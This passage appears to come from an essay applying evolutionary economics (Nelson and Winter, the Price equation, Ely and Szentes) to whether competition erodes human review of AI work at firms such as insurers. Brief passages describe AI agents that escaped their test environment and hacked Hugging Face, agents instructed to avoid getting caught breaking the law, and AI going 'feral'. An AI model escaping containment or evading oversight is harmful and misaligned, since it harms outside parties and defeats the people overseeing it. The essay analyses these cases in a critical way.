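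If buyers understand the software perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price. The price of the overproducing type can fall to zero, and firms then have no reason to spend electricity on building more of that type. Ely and Szentes prove that some sets of prices, but not all, keep the efficient economy stable, meaning that a few machines with altered code cannot outgrow the rest.

When understanding is imperfect, buyers see only a noisy measure of how many machines the seller's machine built. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the noise, the economy then has only one stable equilibrium, in which machines build nothing but machines and human consumption is zero. The efficient economy fails because when an error in the software is very small, the chance of detecting it is much smaller still. Suppose the measure is off by at most a tenth of a machine, and larger misreadings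 are rarer, with their likelihood falling to zero at that limit. Software that builds 1% too many machines is then detected only about 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrapped every copy from a detected machine, the faulty software would still spread by about 0.5% a generation.

The proof shows that the efficient economy is unstable, but not how quickly it would collapse. If the noise in this example were ten times smaller, the fastest-spreading error would gain only 0.005% a generation under the same scrapping policy and would take nearly 14,000 generations to double. Better monitoring would greatly delay the collapse but couldn't rule it out.

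The claim that any imperfection is fatal also depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the probability of the noise changes smoothly. If instead every misreading up to a tenth of a machine were equally likely, software that built 1% too many machines would be detected 5% of the time and would die out under the same scrapping policy.

The assumption that people cannot change the software is the hardest to accept. Firms that noticed a slow drift towards building machines could correct the code or go back to an older version. *The Selfish Machine* objects more broadly to evolutionary arguments about AI because people with foresight choose which systems reproduce, and can choose docile ones even in a ruthless market. Ely and Szentes let people select machines through prices and electricity, and the small errors survive this selection. But their buyers judge each machine by a single measurement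 and cannot act together as consumption falls. If people could repair the software or keep long records, or if there were a government, consumption seems much less likely to fall to zero.

Reviewers could supply the information that buyers in the model lack. But a firm that paid for better inspection would bear the whole cost, while everyone would share the benefit of stopping a faulty line of machines. Profit-maximising firms could therefore buy too little human control, even where it was worth its cost to society.

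### When selection does favor the lowest-cost firm

Between otherwise similar firms, selection can be relied on to favor the one with the lowest costs under these conditions:

- **Reinvestment.** The firm turns its saving into growth or lower prices, and its owners withdraw no larger a share of revenue than its rivals' owners do.
- **Risk.** The saving does not make profits so much more variable that the firm's long-run growth falls or its chance of bankruptcy rises.
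- **Stable ranking.** The same firm remains the cheapest as prices change and as other firms grow or close.
- **No gain from spite.** No firm can improve its chances by lowering the market price at its own expense.
- **Finance.** Outside investors judge firms' prospects correctly, and competition for their money leaves no surplus that an owner could spend on other aims.

If one of these conditions fails, the cheaper firm may still win, but we can't conclude that it will from theory alone. An insurer that dismissed its reviewers and saved 3% would meet the first condition if it cut its premiums, but might fail the second if its software occasionally made very expensive mistakes.

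## Routines, search and selection in Nelson and Winter's theory

In his criticism of Friedman, Winter pointed out that selection can spread a practice only if the firms that prosper with it keep using it. He and Richard Nelson spent much of the next two decades on a theory of firms whose practices persist, and published it as *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, a firm works mostly by routines, which are regular ways of doing things that outlast the employees who perform them. Its managers look for new routines mainly when results disappoint them. Meanwhile, profitable firms invest and grow, so a larger share of the industry's work follows their routines.

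The theory covers both selection and adaptation, which makes it useful for asking which of them would reach a firm's human reviewers first.

### How a firm remembers

In the chapter *Skills*, Nelson and Winter begin with individuals because they see a person's skills as the counterpart of a firm's routines. A skilled person follows a sequence of steps, makes most of the choices involved without noticing them, and can't fully explain how they do it. A good typist types "through" without thinking but slows down to type the same letters backwards. Someone could memorise a written description of how to land an aeroplane and still be unable to land one.

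But skill doesn't guarantee the best choice. Nelson and Winter return to Machlup's driver, who overtakes a truck by judgement alone, and ask whether Americans with that skill should be allowed to drive in England without a test. An American who meets oncoming traffic there may steer to the right, because that has always worked at home. Skilful managers can make the same kind of mistake when technology or market conditions change. A claims reviewer who has spent ten years catching clerks' slips can too, if an AI system now drafts the settlements and makes very different mistakes.

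A firm's routine links many people's skills. On a building site, a worker signals "down a little more" and the crane operator lowers the hook. The operator has to know what the signal means, but neither of them needs to know the other's job. Nelson and Winter write that organisations "remember by doing". They argue that a firm keeps most of its working knowledge in connections like this, and that written manuals can hold only part of it.

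Firms also lose skills they don't use. A skill that somebody uses only briefly every year or two becomes unreliable, and drills cost money and give worse practice than real work. If an insurer dismissed its reviewers for a two-year trial of automatic payment, it would still have the review manual afterwards, but it might have nobody who knew which repair shops pad their bills or which colleague to ask about a strange medical report. An insurer that keeps one employee to take over if the software fails has the same problem, because that employee rarely decides a claim.

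Nelson and Winter remark in a footnote that a complex machine may also hold tacit knowledge, in the sense that it does its job but nobody can explain how. If an insurer's software has settled claims for years, much of what the insurer knew about claims may now be in the software.

A firm's routine is what its people actually do, which can differ from what the rules require. The working day may officially run from nine to five, though little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Similarly, an insurer's policy may require a person to read every claim, but reviewers may open only the large ones. Competition acts on the cost of what reviewers actually do, so an outsider who relied on the written policy would overestimate how much human control had survived.

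Nelson and Winter had in mind large firms that supply much the same goods or services over long periods, so a claims department is close to the ideal case for their theory. They thought it fitted research laboratories and consulting firms less well.

### An approval step as a truce

So far, this account assumes that employees want to follow the routine. Nelson and Winter drop that assumption in a short discussion of routines as truces, where employees have their own interests and firms use control routines to limit the damage. Without financial controls, they suggest, more bank employees would take money from the till or approve doubtful loans to businesses they had a stake in. The controls shape everybody's job even when serious breaches are rare. An approval step can be worth keeping even if the reviewer never rejects anything, because the people who prepare the claims know that somebody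 will look. Hendrycks's companies could therefore be making a mistake when they drop their checks after months without a correction.

But no firm can watch its employees closely enough to control everything they do. Work continues because supervisors, staff and executives have settled into a mostly unwritten arrangement that they all tolerate. People avoid proposals that others might see as an attempt to change the arrangement, even when those proposals would clearly help the firm.

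An approval step in a process that AI otherwise runs could easily be such an arrangement. Suppose an insurer's operations managers want the software to pay claims on its own, the claims staff want to keep deciding them, and the risk officer wants a named person to answer for each payment. They agree that the software will draft every settlement and an employee will approve it. The managers get faster settlements, the staff keep their jobs, and the risk officer gets a signature. If a new manager later shows that the approvals cost 60 cents more per claim than they save, the staff and the risk officer may still resist removing them, because that figure doesn't include what they would lose.

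*When Truces Collapse*, a study of how sales and marketing groups adjusted prices over time, offers some evidence on how much change such arrangements can take. When price changes were small, the two groups worked together even though they interpreted the market differently. Large price changes brought their conflict over information and interests into the open. If approval steps behave similarly, a truce may keep a firm from abolishing human control suddenly but not from eroding it gradually. For example, an insurer could let its software pay claims under $500 by itself this year and claims under $1,000 next year without anyone reopening the original dispute.

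Some routines persist without any bargain. Levitt and March (1988) hold that people in organisations act more on what they consider appropriate or legitimate than on the results they expect. Human reviewers may keep approving insurance claims simply because everyone at the company believes a proper insurer has a person do it.

### Search when results disappoint

Nelson and Winter took their account of how routines change from earlier research on decision-making. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to companies. Managers have a target for profit or sales, and start looking for a better method when results fall below it. They look first near the apparent source of the trouble and at methods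 close to those the firm already uses, and they stop when they find one that brings results back to the target.

Nelson and Winter built a strict version of this rule into a model of economic growth in their 1982 book. A firm kept its technique if it earned at least 16% on its capital. If it earned less, it searched for another, either among techniques similar to its own or among those other firms were using, and switched only if the new one would cost less at current wages.

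Under such a rule, a comfortably profitable insurer can keep reviewers for decades even if they cost more than they save, because nobody has a reason to check. Their jobs are at risk in a bad year, even one they did nothing to cause. A hurricane that produced heavy claims for every insurer could push profits below target and start a search for savings, even if no rival had yet automated anything.

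Luck partly determines what the search finds. The managers might renegotiate the rent and restore profits to the target without ever examining the claims department. But approvals are an obvious place to look, because their cost shows up on the payroll, while most of their benefit comes from preventing wrong payments, which is harder to see.

### The simulation, step by step

The book's best-known simulations concern what Nelson and Winter called Schumpeterian competition, after Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who regarded innovation as the most important way in which firms compete. All the firms make the same product. Each has an amount of capital, K, and a productivity, A, which is its output per unit of capital. Unlike the firms in the growth model, they spend a fixed amount on research for every unit of capital, whether or not they are satisfied with their results. Each period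 stands for a quarter of a year and goes as follows:

1. Each firm produces A × K.
2. The firms' total output determines the price, P. More output means a lower price.
3. Each firm earns a profit per unit of capital of P × A − c − r. Here c is the cost of running a unit of capital, which is the same for every firm, and r is research spending per unit of capital.
4. Each firm may get a chance to imitate or innovate. The probability of each is proportional to what the firm spends on that kind of research in total, so it also rises with K. Imitation reveals the best technique in the industry. Innovation produces a new technique at random.
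5. The firm compares its present technique with any it has just found, and uses the one with the highest productivity in the next period.
6. The firm decides how much to invest. It wants to expand if the price is far enough above its unit cost, but a firm with a large market share may hold back because its own expansion would lower the price. It can spend only what its profits and its lenders allow, and lenders offer more to profitable firms.
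7. The next period begins with the new values of A and K.

Adaptation takes place in steps 4 and 5, where firms change technique, and selection in step 6, where profitable firms gain capital. The two affect each other, because a firm that has grown spends more on research and so gets more chances to improve. A firm with a 2% chance of innovating each quarter waits an average of 50 quarters for an innovation. A firm twice its size waits 25, and then applies the new technique to twice as much capital.

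Nelson and Winter tried different assumptions about what innovation produces. In one version, the productivity of new techniques clusters around a "latent" level that rises steadily with scientific progress outside the industry. A firm that has not innovated for ten years can then catch up in one step. In another version, the productivity of new techniques clusters around the firm's own current level, so a firm that falls behind tends to stay behind.

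### What the runs showed

In one set of runs, the industry began with two to 32 firms of equal size. Half paid for both innovation and imitation, and the other half paid only for imitation. The firms of each kind started identical, but luck in the draws soon made some larger than others.

In *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition* (1978), Nelson and Winter systematically varied their model's assumptions to see what determined how far a few firms came to dominate. Three factors had a significant effect. Concentration tended to be greater when latent productivity grew quickly, because a lucky firm then gained a bigger advantage. It was lower when firms could imitate easily and when large firms held back investment to protect the price.

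Innovators did not reliably win. A firm that only imitated could earn more because it spent less on research and still got the best technique a little later. If imitators grew large and expanded whenever the price covered their costs, they could push the price too low for innovators to recover their research spending. Innovators had room to survive if the large imitators limited their expansion.

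This casts doubt on the idea that the first insurer to remove its human reviewers would take over the market. The pioneer pays for the failed trials and early mistakes, while rivals can wait to see what works. But the simulation assumes that a successful imitator gets the whole technique at once, so it leaves open whether real rivals could copy what works.

### An approval step in the simulation

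A small version of the model, without research or luck, shows how differently selection affects profit and market share. Two insurers each start with 100 units of capital, and each unit costs $20.60 a year to run. The first insurer has a person approve every settlement and handles one claim per unit a year. The second does not require approvals and handles 1.03 claims per unit. A claim therefore costs the first insurer $20.60 and the second $20, a net control cost of 3%. Customers spend a fixed total on claims handling, which gives a price of $21.60 a claim in the first year. Both insurers spend all their profit on new capital at $50 a unit.

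| Year | Price per claim | Profit per claim with approvals | Market share of the insurer with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.60 | $1.00 | 49.3% |
| 2 | $21.04 | $0.44 | 48.9% |
| 3 | $20.72 | $0.12 | 48.6% |
| 4 | $20.54 | −$0.06 | 48.3% |

In the fourth year the insurer with approvals makes a loss, but by then it has lost only about one percentage point of market share. If it kept its approvals and covered its losses from its capital, it would shrink slowly. The price would fall towards $20, where the other insurer stops expanding, so the insurer with approvals would lose at most 60 cents a claim, or 1.2% of its capital a year. At that rate, it would take more than 50 years to lose half of its capital.

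Few boards would wait that long. If this one wants to earn at least 1% on its capital, or 50 cents a claim, profit falls short in the second year and the board starts to search. A saving of 6 cents a claim would then be enough, and cheaper offices might provide it. The gap grows to 38 cents in the third year and 56 cents in the fourth, which is nearly the whole net cost of the approvals. Small savings elsewhere protect the approval step for a year or two, but after that the board has to find a saving about as large as that net cost or accept lower profits.

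The insurer would then probably drop the approvals through adaptation, decades before selection could have removed the firm. Selection would still have played a part, because the rival's expansion lowered the price and prompted the board's decision.

Step 5 of the simulation also makes the decision easier than it would be for a real insurer, because the simulated firm knows the exact productivity of each technique. Managers searching in a hurry might lay off reviewers who save more than they cost, since some losses from unreviewed claims would appear only over the following years, in disputes and fraud.

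### Criticisms and replies

Nelson and Winter admit that they use "routine" very flexibly, to mean anything from a pattern of activity in a whole organisation to one person's skill. This looseness is a difficulty for a theory of selection, which has to specify what persists. For example, an insurer that automates its small claims has partly abandoned the routine "a person approves each payment", but it has kept the routine "settle ordinary claims within three days" and changed a detail. Winter defended the looseness as part of the concept's strength. It does let the theory cover many kinds of work, but anyone measuring whether human control is disappearing has to choose a narrower definition first.

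Foss (2006), in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, questions whether the theory needs routines at all. He observes that the book has influenced management research more than economics, and attributes this to its chapters on routines and organisational capabilities. The simulation partly supports his doubt, since it requires only a productivity figure that carries over from one period to the next. That figure would be enough to predict which insurer grows, but not who inside the firm would fight to keep approvals or whether the firm could bring them back. The account of routines addresses both of these questions.

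A different criticism concerns method. Levin and Reiss, in a comparison of models of research spending and market structure, call Nelson and Winter's approach the most comprehensive in the forces it represents. But they write that this comprehensiveness makes the models impossible to solve mathematically, so economists can only simulate them. A simulation shows what happens for the values tried, and other values might give a different answer. Nelson and Winter responded by varying the values and reporting which ones mattered, as in their work on concentration.

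Testing the two insurers this way shows that the timing of losses depends heavily on an invented number, the cost of capital. The insurer with approvals makes its first loss in the fourth year if capital costs $50 a unit and in the eighth if it costs $100. In both cases, its profit disappears when its market share has fallen by only about one point. Real values have to come from data. Pavitt judges that research since the book has progressed most where it added empirical evidence to the book's concepts, and that this evidence often came from outside evolutionary economics.

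The firms in the simulation also don't forecast prices or adjust their research budgets in anticipation of new technology. Real managers do look ahead, and some have already cut staff because of what they expect AI to do later. Nelson and Winter could reply that forecasting and planning are themselves routines, which a firm performs habitually and not always well. For example, an insurer might assume every autumn that its software will improve as much as it did the year before, and it might be wrong each time.

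Later research gave foresight a larger role. *Dynamic Capabilities*, a 2007 book by Winter, Constance Helfat, David Teece and others, defines a dynamic capability as an organisation's capacity to change its own resources deliberately. An insurer would have one if it let its software pay a random 1% of claims without approval each month and compared the losses with those on approved claims. Before profits fell, its managers would learn whether approvals saved more than they cost. If they didn't, the managers could drop them sooner than a satisficing board would. Otherwise, the managers could use the figures to defend approvals in a bad year.

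Such a capability costs money every year, even if the firm has nothing to change. Winter argued in 2003 that a firm that seldom needs to change may do better to improvise when trouble arrives. An insurer that improvises saves the cost of the trials, but in a crisis it will have to decide what to do about its reviewers without knowing what they are worth.

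## Whether firms can copy and pass on their practices

Winter objected to Friedman that selection can spread only practices that persist. A routine that continues after one claims reviewer leaves may still not survive a merger, a new chief executive or an expansion into another country. Inheritance means how well a practice survives when a firm grows, changes managers or founds new units, and when other firms copy it.

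### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

For insurers, let z be 1 if a firm keeps human review and 0 if it doesn't. We weight firms by size, so the average of z is the share of the industry that has review. A firm's growth factor, w, is its size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and review, which is negative when firms with review grow more slowly than firms without it. Δz is the change in a firm's z over the year. E(wΔz) is the average of w × Δz, so a change in a fast-growing firm counts for more.

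In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) describes the first term as the part of the change caused by selection and the second, often called transmission, as everything else.

Suppose half the industry keeps review and shrinks by 10% a year, while the other half has no review and grows by 10%. Let w be a firm's growth factor, and let z be 1 if the firm has review and 0 if it doesn't. The average of w is 1, the average of z is 0.5, and the average of w × z is 0.45, so the covariance is 0.45 − (1 × 0.5) = −0.05. Selection alone would therefore reduce the share of the industry with review from 50% to 45%. But if 10% of the firms without review restore it after a change of management, the second term is 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.055. This slightly more than offsets the effect of selection, and the share with review ends the year at 50.5%.

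If this happened every year, the share with review would settle at 55%. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) gives the formula geneticists use for a similar balance between selection and harmful mutations. The disadvantaged type keeps a share of μ/s, where μ is the rate at which the other type turns into it and s is its proportional disadvantage in growth. Here μ/s is 0.1/0.18. With perfect inheritance, the share with review would fall to 12% after ten years and keep falling.

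A growth gap of 20 percentage points is very large. If the gap were only three points, selection would not reduce review at all, provided at least 3% of the firms without review restored it each year.

Transmission can also reduce human control. If 10% of the firms with review dropped it, perhaps to copy a successful rival, the second term would be −0.045, nearly as large as the effect of selection. This term includes adaptation because adaptation changes what existing firms do.

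The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict what will happen to any industry. Frank reports that critics have likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. He replies that restating a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see. He also notes that many applications use only the selection term and are criticized for ignoring the other term. Anyone who argues that human control will disappear because firms that keep it grow more slowly is also ignoring that other term.

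### The case that firms inherit badly

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that corporations compete, die and occasionally produce offspring, but don't evolve in any strong sense. Much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, and a chief executive can't be copied into a new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over four generations at most. By contrast, DNA is copied with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread.

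Yudkowsky compares the survival of competent companies to the survival of long-lived stars. We see more of the stars that burn for a long time, but their longevity doesn't make later stars burn longer. He thinks human designers produce the complicated features of corporations, and bankruptcy adds only a little selection.

This is a good argument against expecting selection to build anything complicated, but dropping an approval step is simple. A commenter on the essay points out that one round of selection can matter a great deal, and gives the example of a self-copying machine that loses its off switch. An insurer can also spread a practice by growing, without having offspring. If it grows from 5% of the market to 50% and still pays claims without review, far more claims go unreviewed.

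In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that corporations vary and face selection but don't replicate. If they could replicate, he writes, every business today might descend from a single, extremely efficient company of 50 years ago. He doubts that companies keep their strengths as they grow, because successful ones become sluggish and a new division may have none of its parent's strengths.

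Branwen also explains that copying the survivors is hard because bankruptcy is a single piece of information about a company that may have made millions of decisions. If an insurer failed two years after dismissing its reviewers, its rivals could blame the dismissals, its investments or a bad hurricane season.

But the absence of one company that runs everything shows only that firms don't pass on their overall efficiency very well. That efficiency depends on thousands of practices and the people who carry them out. A single practice, such as paying small claims automatically, could spread from one office to the next much more reliably.

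### What happens when firms copy a practice

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) examined 122 attempts, in eight companies, to transfer a best practice from one part of a company to another. It found that the main barriers concerned knowledge rather than a lack of motivation, which is the usual explanation. The recipients couldn't absorb what they were told, nobody was sure why the practice worked, or the two units had a difficult relationship.

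A unit can also adopt a practice and then lose it. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Szulanski's work describes a late stage in which the new practice is becoming routine, but difficulties can still lead people to return to the old one. This kind of reversal cancelled selection in the example. These findings help explain why transfers are hard, but they don't include the yearly rate of reversal that we would need for the Price equation.

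An experiment in Indian cotton-weaving firms gives a rough idea of that rate. Between 2008 and 2010, economists worked with a consulting company to improve the firms' management. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 firms, and a randomly chosen group of plants received the full help. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years later and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the control plants. Managers leaving and directors lacking time were among the most common explanations for the losses.

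Bloom and colleagues found that many of the practices had spread to the same firms' other plants, but few had spread to other firms in the study. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the practices raised looms per employee by 26.7%, though Bloom and colleagues found that neither the rise in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant. If the gain was anywhere near that size, rivals failed for nine years to copy very valuable practices.

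So Yudkowsky and Branwen seem to be right that practices depend on particular people, but too pessimistic about what a firm can pass on to its own units. Losing half the practices in nine years means losing about 7% a year, if the rate was steady. If firms without review restored it at that rate, the share of the industry with review in the example would settle at about 41%, despite the growth gap of 20 points.

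However, the reversals might not favor human control. The Indian plants lost practices that needed a manager's attention. Human review needs attention too, since somebody has to recruit reviewers, train them and notice when they stop reading the claims. An insurer that neglects review can lose it, and would have to make an effort to get it back. If 7% of the firms with review lost it each year and nobody restored it, firms' failure to pass on their practices would make human control disappear faster.

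### Practices written into software

Software is much easier to copy than a firm's practices. Branwen contrasts corporations with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that anyone with the code can copy repeatedly without making it play worse.

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies this to companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a team that works well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all of Google's middle managers. Patel argues that this would solve Branwen's problem, because a company made of code could pass on its culture and working knowledge, and that AI firms would then evolve in a way that human firms can't.

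Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, says he is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay is also about AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, which is much more than an insurer needs to automate its claims.

A weaker version of the argument already applies to ordinary software. An insurer whose program pays claims without human approval can open an office in another city and run the same program there on the first day. A rival with human review has to find and train people for its new office, and they may take years to become as good as the reviewers at headquarters. The insurer without review can therefore copy its practice to new offices more reliably, in addition to any cost advantage it has.

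Firms can also build the rule that a person must approve each payment into software, and a program that blocks payment until somebody clicks "approve" can be copied as exactly as one that pays without approval. But copying the program doesn't copy the reviewer's judgement, so a fast-growing insurer could have an approval step in every office and competent reviewers in only a few.

Exact copying also doesn't guarantee that a practice lasts. Software makes a firm's offices more alike, but it may make the whole firm easier to change over time. For example, a new chief executive who distrusts automatic payment could require human approval in every office in an afternoon, as long as the firm still had people to give it.

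Patel expects copying between firms to remain difficult. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or clone AI workers with the same skills, but it couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data behind it without stealing them. If he is right, automated firms would resemble the Indian weavers, whose practices spread more easily within a firm than between firms. This would favor selection over imitation, because the most successful firm could grow without its rivals catching up.

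### When competitors rent the same software

Many firms don't build their own AI systems, though. If every insurer rents the same claims software and uses it in the same way, insurers don't differ in how much control humans keep, and the selection term is zero.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about tiny self-copying machines. Their makers could encrypt the instructions so that a single error would scramble them all, leaving no working variants for selection to act on. Selection depends on how much a trait varies as well as on how much it affects growth. In the example with a 20-point growth gap, the share of the industry with human review falls by five percentage points in a year when half the industry has it, but by less than one point when only 5% does.

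Copying a winner reduces variation among firms, just as eliminating the losers does. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which retired Internet Explorer and built its new browser, Edge, on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Microsoft stayed in business, but the two companies' browsers became more alike.

Firms that use the same software can still differ in how much work they leave to people. Two insurers, for example, can rent the same program and set different limits above which a person must approve a payment. Hendrycks similarly expects variation to persist because users will adapt AI agents to their own needs. Nobody seems to have measured whether firms that use the same AI vendor come to supervise the AI in more similar ways.

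A vendor could still change practices across an industry at once. Suppose 80% of insurers use one program, and an update turns off human approval for claims under $1,000. Unless the insurers notice and turn it back on, human control falls across most of the market without any insurer losing a customer. A law or a worried vendor could restore human control in the same way.

### Natural selection or breeding

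Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet the requirement of inheritance. A new system only has to resemble earlier ones, whether its makers copied the code, reused the training data or imitated an older system's behavior. He adds that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that software could pass through many generations in minutes.

He expects this process to favor "selfish" systems, meaning systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and more companies will want one like it.

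The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that meeting the minimal conditions for natural selection doesn't determine which traits spread. Dogs meet those conditions too, but people controlled which dogs bred and often chose gentle, obedient ones. They argue that AI systems are still domesticated by this standard. They add that AI developers borrow from each other so freely that lines of descent mix, which weakens selection further.

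Boudry and Friederich also give aviation as an example of competition making a dangerous technology much safer. Airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, under regulators who required it. The two admit that AI is harder to steer because even its designers don't fully understand it. They answer that farmers bred plants for centuries without knowing about genes, though some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. They do agree with Hendrycks that selection could well make AI systems dangerous if the systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

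I think this reply works better against the fear of selfish AI than against the claim about human control. Breeders tend to get the traits they select for. An insurer that chooses its claims software by the cost of settling a claim selects for software that needs fewer human reviewers, even though that software may be perfectly obedient. Breeding also requires a person to do the choosing, and if the insurer later lets an AI system choose the next version of the software, people no longer control which version spreads.

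### Selection inside the firm

Practices can also compete within a single company. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to organisations with both people and AI agents. One term covers selection between groups, such as firms or departments. Others cover selection among the people in a group, selection among its AI agents, and how the two affect each other.

In Harré's model, each set of rules for supervising these agents has a fitness equal to what it adds to performance minus what it costs to monitor, enforce, coordinate and update. A set of rules spreads if its fitness is above the average, so one whose benefits exceed its costs can still become less common. For example, an approval step that saves $1.50 per claim and costs $1 will lose to an automatic check that saves $1.20 and costs 10 cents.

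The model is theoretical, and Harré doesn't estimate these values for real firms. One of his cases is an Amazon scheduling system that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy but led to absences and protests. Harré treats the system's eventual withdrawal as selection against bad rules. But Amazon changed its practice and stayed in business, so this was selection among practices inside one company and adaptation at the level of firms.

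Harré's equation tracks which people and agents gain influence, but it has no separate term for an agent that stays in place and changes its own behavior. This omission matters for AI because software that learns on the job changes in this way.

The speed of adaptation also matters. Harré notes that AI agents can adapt in milliseconds, people in days or weeks, and institutional rules in months or years. Frank shows that the more rounds of selection occur within groups for each round between groups, the more the changes within groups dominate.

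Suppose reviewers are worth their cost and the growth rates in the earlier example are reversed. The insurers with human review, which make up half the industry, now grow by 10% a year, and the half without it shrinks by 10%. Selection alone would raise the share of claims that people review from 50% to 55%. But the growing insurers update their software every month and judge each version by how quickly it settles claims. If each update switches 1% of the claims still reviewed by people to automatic payment, the share of these insurers' claims that people review falls by about 11% in a year. Across the industry, the share falls to just under 49%, even though the insurers with reviewers have grown and the others have shrunk.

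## When keeping humans in charge lowers a firm's profit

Selection works against human control only where control costs a firm more than it brings in. The costs are mainly wages and delay. Against them stand the mistakes that reviewers catch, the lawsuits and fines they prevent, better insurance terms, and anything extra that customers will pay for a human decision. With invented figures for two kinds of claim, an insurer's sums might look like this:

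| Per claim | Cracked windscreen | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| Handling cost without review | $20 | $400 |
| Reviewers' wages | $1.00 | $20 |
| Delay | $0.20 | $4 |
| Wrong payments prevented | −$0.40 | −$25 |
| Lawsuits and fines avoided | −$0.05 | −$6 |
| Lower insurance premiums | −$0.05 | −$2 |
| Extra that customers pay | −$0.10 | −$1 |
| Net control cost | $0.60 (3%) | −$10 (−2.5%) |

Competition would push this insurer to stop reviewing windscreen claims and to keep reviewing injury claims.

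### Errors and delay

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when catching errors is enough to pay for a review. Let q be the chance that the software is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that an error remains afterwards. Accepting the software's answer costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

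q < 1 − r − c/L.

If the software is right on 99.5% of claims and human review cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, reviewers prevent an error in 0.4% of claims. A $1 review then pays for itself when an error costs more than $250. If the software improves to 99.8% and the error rate after review stays at 0.1%, that threshold rises to $1,000. Better software can make human control unprofitable for many claims even if wages don't change.

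How much review a firm needs also depends on which software it buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. An insurer that switched from the first to the second would need about a quarter less review.

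Reviewers save a firm money only if they check the things that would expose an error. In the same paper, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran generic checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI models did the reviewing. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where it never looked at such a line. Trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses later, assuming that a missed defect wastes 600 minutes. In another test, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so review could have been skipped, though this was known only because someone had counted the errors.

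How much a delay costs a firm depends on the product. A day's wait hardly matters for an injury claim that takes months, but a shop would lose the sale if somebody had to approve each card payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every decision the strongest and slowest form of control. It describes two alternatives, one in which people step in only for exceptions and another in which they set objectives and check overall results. It describes the second as fast but late to reveal harm to individuals. The paper recommends combining all three forms according to what is at stake.

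### Harm to people outside the firm

The insurer's calculation includes only what the insurer pays or receives. If its software wrongly refuses a $5,000 claim and the customer gives up, the insurer keeps the $5,000. A reviewer who corrects that mistake costs the insurer both her wages and the claim. So the insurer has good reason to pay for catching overpayments, but much less reason to pay for catching underpayments, unless customers complain, leave or sue. Competition can remove this kind of review even if the review is worth far more to customers than it costs.

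Courts can make a firm pay for some of the harm it causes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the conduct behind this and other incidents, and to pay damages. An advocacy group had already sued over the same attack, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). If such suits succeed, AI companies will have to count harm to outsiders as a cost of weak control. But their success is uncertain. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

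The outsiders harmed can include a company's rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning, in its share-sale filing, that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A company that causes such an incident bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

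### Insurance against AI's mistakes

A firm that is insured against its software's mistakes gains less from catching them, unless its insurer charges less when people review the software's work. But insurers have begun to leave more of these losses with the firm. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability coverage, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. It is unclear how many insurers will do so. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to use it.

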